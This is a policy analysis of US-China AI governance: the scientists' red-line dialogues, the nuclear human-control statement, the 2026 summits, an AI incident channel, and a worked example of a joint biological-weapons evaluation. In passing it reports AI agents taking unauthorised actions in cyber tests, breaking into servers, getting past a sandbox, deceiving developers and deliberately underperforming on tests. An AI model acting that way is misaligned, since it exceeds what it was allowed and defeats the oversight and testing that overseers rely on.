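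Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English text below an official Chinese translation, and the two do not quite match. In the English version, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in the Chinese they should commit to working together on prevention. The English version puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. No policy depends on those figures, but similar discrepancies in a treaty would cause trouble.

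Less than two weeks later, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took a similar message to Washington. At a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill, they and two Western scientists warned that advanced AI could plausibly become uncontrollable. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology and risk monitoring, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

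### The Brookings and Tsinghua talks

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a less public, longer-running dialogue on AI in national security since October 2019. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports 14 rounds. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams met in neutral countries with funding from two private foundations.

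The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, according to Brookings (2025), so they wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024, five years into the dialogue. A red line on "autonomous" cyberattacks would be of little use if one side took the word to mean that no human ordered the attack and the other took it to mean that no human could have stopped it. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the exercise helped the teams "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge".

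R. David Edelman, an American participant, describes the dialogue in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The shared interests he discussed included the cyber and biological risks that the London scientists had chosen. Dong has since argued for something stricter than trust in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), citing a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests.

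Such talks also carry risks. Guest and Williams warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal how advanced their own country's capabilities are. A glossary is fairly safe in both respects, while a detailed conversation about how to test a model for bioweapons knowledge would be riskier.

### Three wider statements

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. BAAI, Beijing-AISI and Z.ai signed as organisations. With less than a month to go, governments have not done so.

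The organisers endorse no particular red line. One of their examples adapts the Beijing red line on replication. It adds "significantly" before "improving" and requires only "explicit human authorization", whereas the Beijing version also requires human assistance. A system that rebuilt itself without help after a manager had approved the project would therefore violate the Beijing red line but not theirs.

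The campaign's account of progress is also generous. Its French-language page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, counts Premier Li Qiang among the supporters of binding international guardrails. In the July 2025 speech that MIRI quotes, Li asked for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", but did not call it binding. The campaign lists representatives of the EU and seven countries at its workshops, but none from China or the United States.

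In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further than any of the dialogues. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as Chinese signatories. The institute does not explain how to measure public buy-in, which would be especially difficult in a country where officials control public debate.

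The Singapore Consensus lists priorities for AI safety research. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin helped lead the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Both it and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) call for better ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and for secure facilities for evaluating models. The 2026 edition also sorts the priorities by policy area. Governments can easily support such a list because it forbids nothing, but they would need much of the research before they could enforce a red line.

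### Did the scientists influence Beijing?

The dialogues' Chinese founders were worried about AI before the dialogues began. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) shows that Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi had signed a warning about extinction from AI five months before Ditchley Park. The organisers invited people who were already concerned, so the statements reveal little about what the average Chinese scientist thinks. The number of statements also exaggerates their support, because the same people keep signing. Yao, for example, signed all five dialogue statements, the Global Call and the superintelligence statement.

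Signing also commits signatories to little. Most hold no government office, and the signatures of those who run companies did not bind the companies. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, but less than a year later the company missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. CAICT ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority four months after two of its staff signed the Shanghai statement.

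There is better evidence that the scientists had access to officials. The day after agreeing on the Beijing lines, they presented them to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own announcement, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, received the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton on 24 July 2025, during that dialogue. Yao was also there. Chen sits on the Politburo, but as Concordia AI points out, the official accounts do not reveal which risks they discussed.

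*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang Ya-Qin making the strongest claim, that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference for their policies. He is in a position to know, but he also helped found the series. He gave no example, though the dates allow a rough check.

| Idea | Scientists' statement | Chinese text or speech | Other explanations |
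|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut AI down | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | China's UN ambassador spoke of a "stop button" in July 2023 | The official came first |
| AI that copies itself and seeks power | Beijing, March 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Researchers abroad had discussed both for years |
| Early-warning thresholds | Venice, September 2024 | CnAISDA's founding document, February 2025 | Zhou Bowen proposed yellow lines in July 2024 |
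| Models that already deceive their developers | Shanghai, July 2025 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260 cited industry reports |
| US-China coordination on AI misuse | London, April 2026 | Xi and Trump agreed to a government dialogue on AI, May 2026 | Officials were already preparing for the summit |

The first row is evidence against the idea that the government got its concern about human control from scientists, because the ambassador's remarks, which MIRI quotes, came three months before the first dialogue. The third row is the most persuasive because Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan, whom Singer and colleagues identify as leading figures behind CnAISDA, also signed in Venice. Even there, the dialogue may only have given them another place to promote an idea they already held.

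On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, CAICT and other CnAISDA members released the updated company commitments, with new language on frontier risks, according to Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). They could hardly have drafted, translated and cleared a bilingual text overnight, so they must have written most of it before the scientists signed theirs. The timing therefore doesn't show that the scientists' text influenced the commitments.

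The dialogues may matter more for their influence on participants than for the phrases others borrow from their statements. Wei Kai signed in Shanghai and has since become a vice-chair of TC260's WG9. If WG9 writes a test for deception, one of its leaders will already have discussed the subject with the foreigners who study it most. The statements also show that officials tolerate this kind of agreement, since Fu Ying, a former vice minister, would presumably not keep signing texts that the leadership objected to.

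The government has not adopted the scientists' more cautious proposals, although state media sometimes print them. In February 2026, Zeng Yi told a People's Daily commentator that it was "better to slow down a bit" and make superintelligence safe first. China Daily published the interview in *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

### What the statements leave out

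None of the five Beijing red lines concerns political speech, so a model could praise the Party, insult it or refuse to discuss it without crossing any of them. Leaving political speech out was probably necessary for agreement, but it also means that no one can infer the Chinese scientists' views on censorship from their signatures.

Chinese officials addressed the subject in their own text, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, its signatories resolved to combat the use of AI "to manipulate public opinion" and spread disinformation, while respecting domestic law, which in China includes the rules on political content.

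Vaguer wording can also bring the subject back. The scientists at Ditchley Park wanted AI to follow "appropriate norms and values" but did not settle whose. The CAC could say that its Core Socialist Values are the appropriate ones. The Global Call's examples include a ban on superhuman persuasion in influence campaigns that target "elections and social stability". That phrase might make an American reader think of foreign interference in a vote and a Chinese censor think of a protest.

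In the dialogues, the scientists also said little about governments' own use of AI. In London they limited their warning to non-state actors, so it did not cover a cyberattack by an intelligence service. Their five main statements do not propose limits on autonomous weapons, although the Global Call includes such limits among its examples of red lines.

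## What has China's government agreed with other governments?

China and the United States officially share one clear limit on AI, which is that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Xi and Biden announced it in November 2024. The two governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about incidents, but neither arrangement forbids anything. American officials say the two countries' presidents also reached a broader understanding on military AI at a meeting in November 2026, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not mention it.

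| Subject | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks | November 2023 | China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both governments published it, but it is not a treaty |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Both governments published it, in separate texts |
| Human involvement in major military action | November 2026 | Only American officials announced it |
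| Joint safety rules for AI | November 2026 | Only President Trump announced it |
| Slowing frontier development | September 2026 | Both governments refused |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Neither government signed |

### Bletchley and Geneva

The Bletchley Declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or a failure to control them. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. By signing it, China acknowledged the main catastrophic risks almost a year before TC260 published its first framework. However, the signatories agreed only to study the risks together and to write policies that suit their own circumstances, so China did not have to change any of its rules.

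The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 produced even less in writing. The two delegations issued separate accounts. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and named the United Nations as the proper place to govern the technology. They announced no second round. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), recent talks between the two countries have "yielded little other than frustration".

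### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Six months after Geneva, Xi and Biden met in Lima on the sidelines of a Pacific summit. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months. The Biden administration had put its own prohibition in a national security memo in October, but China had been unwilling to make a public declaration.

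In Lima the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary repeated the point, so neither government can easily claim later that the other invented it. This is the nearest thing the two states have to an official AI red line, because it rules out a use of AI whatever the military benefit and came from the two people with the authority to order a nuclear strike. Neither side had to give up much to agree, since neither leader had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine and no company stood to lose sales.

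The sentence covers less than it may seem to. The published wording is about using nuclear weapons, though GZERO Media describes it as applying to decisions to "deploy" them. An AI system that advised moving missiles out of their bases would therefore not obviously break it, and neither would one that shaped the decision to use them. For example, an AI system might classify an object on a radar screen as an incoming missile and recommend a response when the president has ten minutes to choose. A human would make the decision, but almost everything they knew would come from the AI system. America's 2022 nuclear policy was stricter on this because it kept a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, while the Lima statement doesn't mention the actions that inform it.

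The statement also does not define "human control". In peacetime, a leader might order a system to launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack destroys the command headquarters. One could argue that the leader controlled that launch by giving the order years earlier, or that nobody controlled it. The statement does not cover AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems, which could be just as dangerous as an automated launch. It includes no way to check compliance and does not commit any other nuclear power.

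The presidents of China, the United States and Russia could have extended it when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without setting a date. Croucher (2026), *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists agreements on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials and nuclear war, but none on AI. Adding a sentence that two of the three countries had already accepted would have required little of them, although Russia may have objected.

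### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

Accounts differ on what the US and Chinese governments agreed on AI when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to a new round of talks but announced few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed the idea without formalising it. Both could be true if the leaders approved the talks and left everything else to their officials.

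The US and Chinese governments described their wider relationship in almost identical words. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase China also uses. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counted the start of new institutions for dealing with mutual vulnerabilities among the summit's "profound yet less eye-catching" achievements.

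Some American arguments for the talks had little to do with safety. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that the talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going". She also said staying away would make it harder to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chinese officials can read such remarks, which give them a reason to send people who will say little about how China's models work.

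US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, held the first substantial meeting in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides might meet again in about two months. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

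Chinese state media described the AI talks as part of the trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during consultations on economic and trade issues. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Either the ministry did not count the Geneva talks or it meant the first of a new series.

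The change of personnel may matter more than the numbering. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva, while the lead negotiators in New York were the officials who bargain over tariffs and chips. These officials have the standing to make a deal, but their role also makes it easier for either side to demand something in return for a safety measure.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the notification system could be the first mechanism between the United States and China specifically for an AI crisis, and that it requires the two countries to admit shared weakness but not to trust each other. In one discouraging precedent, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the two sides could readily set up such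 a system but doubted that they would use it effectively. He also pointed out that the companies, which would usually be the first to know about an incident, had no part in it.

### What the Washington summit produced

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for his first state visit to the United States since 2015. On the morning of their talks, Trump wrote that "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said that China's position was the same and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

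Xinhua's account of the talks is hard to reconcile with Trump's post. According to Xinhua, Xi proposed that the two sides continue their AI dialogue, prevent misuse together and make the most of their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. In the same account, Trump said AI concerns humanity's future and agreed that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. The account does not mention his opposition to new guardrails.

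The summit ended "without a formal AI agreement", according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two governments then published separate lists of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
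| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese texts match except for the name and a preposition, so officials must have negotiated them line by line. The texts therefore carry more weight than anything either president said on the day. The American version comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

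CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The American text uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI, while researchers reserve the term for the far stronger systems that the statement of October 2025 proposed to prohibit. If the two governments ever wrote a limit on "super intelligence", one could read it as covering every chatbot and the other as covering only systems that do not yet exist.

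Nobody has defined the incidents either. In September Bessent spoke of threats to national security. By November he wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

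A channel between two governments would help in incidents like the summer's only if each could get the facts quickly from its own companies, and if they had agreed beforehand to tell each other about near misses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, both the model and the company that lost control of it were American. Washington might think this was none of Beijing's business, although the agents could as easily have attacked a server in Shanghai. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got past its sandbox in London while British testers were running it, and China's government may have learned of it only from them.

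*The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026) also lists easier access to American technology among Xi's main aims for the summit, but found that the two sides announced no relaxation of export controls. Even so, on 28 September Beijing publicly called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

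### Did the November meeting take place?

On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". This was the most specific agenda either government had offered. China could contribute to it, since Chinese companies already test chatbots before release, though they mostly check content.

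A week later, the talks were still pending. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" with agriculture and energy as areas for more cooperation. Xinhua did not mention a session of the AI dialogue in its account. Officials may have held one privately or counted the presidents' meeting as the promised exchange, but no results of a separate session were public by early December. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which is the closest thing to a follow-up. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

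American officials made larger claims after returning home. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The same day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him stating two different rules. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

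A rule requiring human control over any military decision would prohibit a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile. A rule covering only major actions would probably permit that gun, along with many armed drones. Eight days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

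If Bessent is right, the new rule goes well beyond the nuclear statement. The Chinese summary in 2024 repeated the nuclear point, but Xinhua's 2026 account contains only Xi's general sentence about human control, which he has used since July. Bessent may have heard that sentence as a promise about weapons, or Xi may have agreed to more than his officials wanted to publish. No Chinese text has confirmed the military understanding, so it remains an American claim about what Xi accepted.

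### Why both governments refused to slow down

On 14 September, China's foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown as fearmongering. Amodei had warned of "grave danger" to everyone if China took the lead. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up. A slowdown disadvantages the country that is behind, because it tends to keep that country behind.

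Trump refused for the opposite reason, that the United States is ahead and he wants it to stay there. According to the German Marshall Fund, he wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that his own leadership and regulatory powers were protection enough. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November he again opposed global regulation, on the same day he said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good.

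Those two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because a deal between two presidents is not global regulation. His administration has also been more cautious than his posts suggest. It reviews frontier models before release under a scheme the German Marshall Fund calls voluntary in name only.

Each government has a grievance that makes restraint harder to justify at home. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation "groundless". If the agencies are right, Chinese developers could use an American slowdown to copy what American labs had already built. But China's progress would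 also depend partly on America's, so both might slow together.

China's grievance is over American chip controls, and Roytburg reports that loosening them was among Xi's main requests in Washington. The Commerce Department instead tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy, and that Chinese firms had ordered few of them. He described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. To Beijing, that makes the chip controls and the safety talks look like parts of one policy.

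*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen as saying that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with easy subjects might build trust. Within AI, the alert channel is a similarly easy subject, because neither country has to give up a model, a chip or a customer for it.

### The United Nations and China's own organisation

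China prefers to negotiate AI rules at the United Nations, as its delegation said in Geneva. One practical reason is that developing countries, many of which share its complaints about access to technology, have a majority in the General Assembly. Another is that China has a veto in the Security Council. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, but it set no limits on dangerous models. China's diplomacy at the UN has focused at least as much on access to AI as on restricting its uses.

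China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Its 29 member countries include no major Western democracy. China presents it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The organisation could still help spread testing methods to countries that have none. But a red line adopted there would bind few frontier developers outside China, and the United States would have no reason to treat it as its own.

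Autonomous weapons are the one area where a UN forum has begun to draft rules. The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reports that governments in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start work after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and whether it will be legally binding is undecided. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so China did not block the decision.

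China has said for years that it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper it described the unacceptable kind very narrowly. Such a weapon would be lethal, act without human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all of these conditions to be unacceptable, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. Few armies would want a weapon that met them all. In the new talks, China and the United States could write down what Bessent says their presidents agreed, and they would have to choose between the words "any" and "major".

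China also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China had signed the broader declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign, so China has no general objection to French initiatives. The content cannot have been the main obstacle either, since China had agreed to incident alerts with Washington six weeks earlier. Beijing prefers not to make rules in a small group of mostly Western signatories, and because the United States also stayed out, not signing did China no diplomatic harm.

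## Which red lines do not depend on agreement about content?

China and the United States could share red lines on nuclear launch, biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and AI that copies itself or resists shutdown without agreeing on what a chatbot may write about politics. The same is true of a ban on unsupervised self-improvement, but at present it would require both countries to give up more than they are willing to. A ban on mass manipulation with synthetic media would depend on agreement about content, because negotiators would have to decide which persuasion is harmful.

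These verdicts rest on four tests. A line passes the fear test if it concerns a harm that both governments fear enough to limit themselves as well as others. It passes on definition if negotiators can describe the harm without saying which speech is harmful. It passes on measurement if someone can tell with reasonable confidence that a system or a state has crossed it. The fourth test is how much a country that kept the line would lose to one that did not. Failing on definition is worse than failing on measurement, because research may improve measurement but will not settle a dispute about values.

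| Candidate red line | Fear | Definition | Measurement | Cost | Verdict and deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Shared | Clear | Very hard from outside | Low | Already shared, because neither leader wants to hand over the decision |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Shared | Clear | Fair | Low for hosted models, higher for open-weight ones | The best new candidate, because both countries could mark the same test the same way |
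| AI attacks on critical infrastructure | Shared | Clear once states list the targets | Fair in simulations, poor in real attacks | High if it covers state hacking | Possible for attacks that nobody ordered, because both states want to keep their own cyber tools |
| Self-replication and evasion of shutdown | Shared by officials, but Trump dismisses the larger danger | Clear if it covers only unauthorised acts | Unreliable | Low | Possible, because nobody profits from the behaviour |
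| Unsupervised self-improvement | Partly shared | Possible | Hard, because it happens inside companies | Very high | Not yet, because of the cost |
| Mass manipulation by synthetic media | Each fears it from the other | Fails | Possible only for labels and reach | Mixed | No, because the definition depends on content |

### What the two countries' documents have in common

The most systematic evidence on shared fears comes from McGlynn, Ding et al. (2025), who compared more than 40 policy and company governance documents from the two countries. They looked for overlap in the risks and measures covered, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance texts. They read the documents in their original languages, which matters because one Chinese word covers both safety and security. They found strong overlap in some areas and moderate overlap in others.

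*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compares statements by experts and policymakers. People in both countries worried about loss of control, but only the Chinese discussion covered content that might "incite the subversion of state power". The American discussion covered the US AI Safety Institute's work to develop the science of AI safety and help set international standards.

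Overlap of this kind is a fairly weak sign of what a government would agree to. A state can mention a risk in many documents and still refuse to give anything up to reduce it. Both studies also predate Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability seems to have "spooked" American officials into opening talks with China, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*

China and the United States can also use the same words to mean different things. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks begin by settling what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours count as serious loss of control. A longer version on CCTV News explains that Americans who talk about major risk tend to mean a disaster for humanity, while Chinese officials tend to mean specific harms from AI already in use. A red line therefore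 has to describe an event, such as a model giving someone a working synthesis route for a nerve agent, rather than a category of risk.

### Nuclear launch

The red line against AI control of nuclear launch easily passes three of the tests. Both governments have published the commitment, it has nothing to do with speech, and keeping it requires little sacrifice. It does poorly on the measurement test because neither country will let the other inspect its command systems. That is less of a problem than usual because each side has its own reason to comply, since a president who let a machine launch missiles would be in danger from the machine's mistakes as well as the enemy's.

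Rivals have helped each other with this kind of safety before. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The early links were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

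### Biological and chemical weapons

A red line against AI help with biological or chemical weapons would add little to what China and the United States have already promised, since both have joined the conventions that ban these weapons. Xiao Qian, a central figure in the unofficial talks at Tsinghua University, said in the CCTV account that preventing the misuse of AI was in China's interest, and several American policy researchers agreed. The account describes keeping AI from terrorists as "low-hanging fruit", meaning that specialists from both countries already agree on it.

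The line is also easy to separate from politics, because a Chinese and an American chemist should agree on whether a procedure produces a toxin.

The main difficulty is the cost to developers. A company whose model crossed the line could not publish the weights, though it could still offer the model to approved vaccine researchers through its own service. Chinese developers rely more on open release than the leading American developers do, so this restriction would cost them more. But few of their customers need help with pathogens, so removing the most dangerous biology from the training data should lose them fewer sales than, for example, removing the ability to write code.

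### A joint test with invented numbers

Suppose the two countries want to know whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. The numbers in this example are invented. Their scientists write 200 laboratory tasks, each with one correct answer fixed in advance, and keep the tasks secret. A typical task is to find the error in a procedure for growing a harmless virus that behaves much like a dangerous one. The scientists could start from WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two public sets of biology questions that Shanghai AI Lab's framework already recommends, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

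The scientists set the threshold at 60%, the average score of trained graduate students. The developer supplies a version of the model that does not refuse, so that the test measures what the model knows rather than whether it will answer. Since the 200 tasks are only a sample of what might go wrong in a laboratory, the score has a margin of error. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 55% on 200 tasks has a margin of about 7 percentage points.

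| Invented model | Correct answers out of 200 | Score | 95% range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 43–57% | Below the threshold |
| B | 110 | 55% | 48–62% | Unclear |
| C | 140 | 70% | 64–76% | Above the threshold |

The agreement has to plan for cases like Model B. The two sides could hold another 600 tasks in reserve and keep the weights private until the model has attempted them. If it still scored 55% over all 800 tasks, the margin of error would shrink to about 3.4 points, giving a range of 52–58%, and the model would pass. If the two laboratories marked four of the original 200 answers differently, the score would change by no more than 2 points, and they could resolve the disagreement by checking the agreed answers.

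The margin accounts only for chance in the scientists' choice of tasks. It does not account for a model that deliberately underperforms, or for a developer that obtains the tasks and trains its model to fail them. The test also does not show whether an untrained person could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. A result below the threshold is therefore weaker than it sounds, but both governments would at least have the same result.

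Now suppose they replace the biology with 200 questions about Chinese politics. In 150 replies, the model gives an account that Chinese officials suppress, such as a description of the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. In the other 50, it repeats the official line. An American assessor passes the 150 and scores the model at 75%, while a Chinese assessor passes the 50 and scores it at 25%. The margin of error on each score is about 6 points, far smaller than the 50-point gap between them. With 20,000 questions, the margin would fall to 0.6 points and the gap would stay the same. A larger test can settle the doubt about Model B, but it can't resolve a political disagreement about which answers should pass.

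The US and China judge some politically sensitive answers in nearly opposite ways. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the US Commerce Department faulted answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, while China's pre-release standard treats answers that harm the nation's image as failures. A developer could not satisfy both on the most sensitive subjects.

### Attacks that neither government ordered

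The US and Chinese governments both fear an AI attack on a power grid or a hospital network, but they also have an interest in using AI for hacking. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, cites two examples. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of links to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate espionage against roughly 30 organisations. By June 2026, according to a press report, the US National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations. Khalid thinks it is hopeless to ask China to give up a capability that the US is already preparing to use, and proposes an agreement on conduct. The two governments would list the kinds of civilian infrastructure that are off limits and decide what each should do when an autonomous system does something neither ordered.

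The second half of that proposal, a ban on letting agents attack without orders, would be much easier for both militaries to accept than the first. Neither would give anything up, since no general wants weapons that could start a war without orders. The first half, a ban on all AI attacks against listed targets, would limit war plans that neither military will discuss.

The states would have to say how much harm counts. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they find consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and with California's law on frontier AI. Negotiators could use that figure for a red line and set a yellow line well below it as an early warning. One recent case would probably fall between the two lines. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian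 health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's individual records were accessed. The incident was not a catastrophe, but an early warning should cover a model that breaks into a government system without orders.

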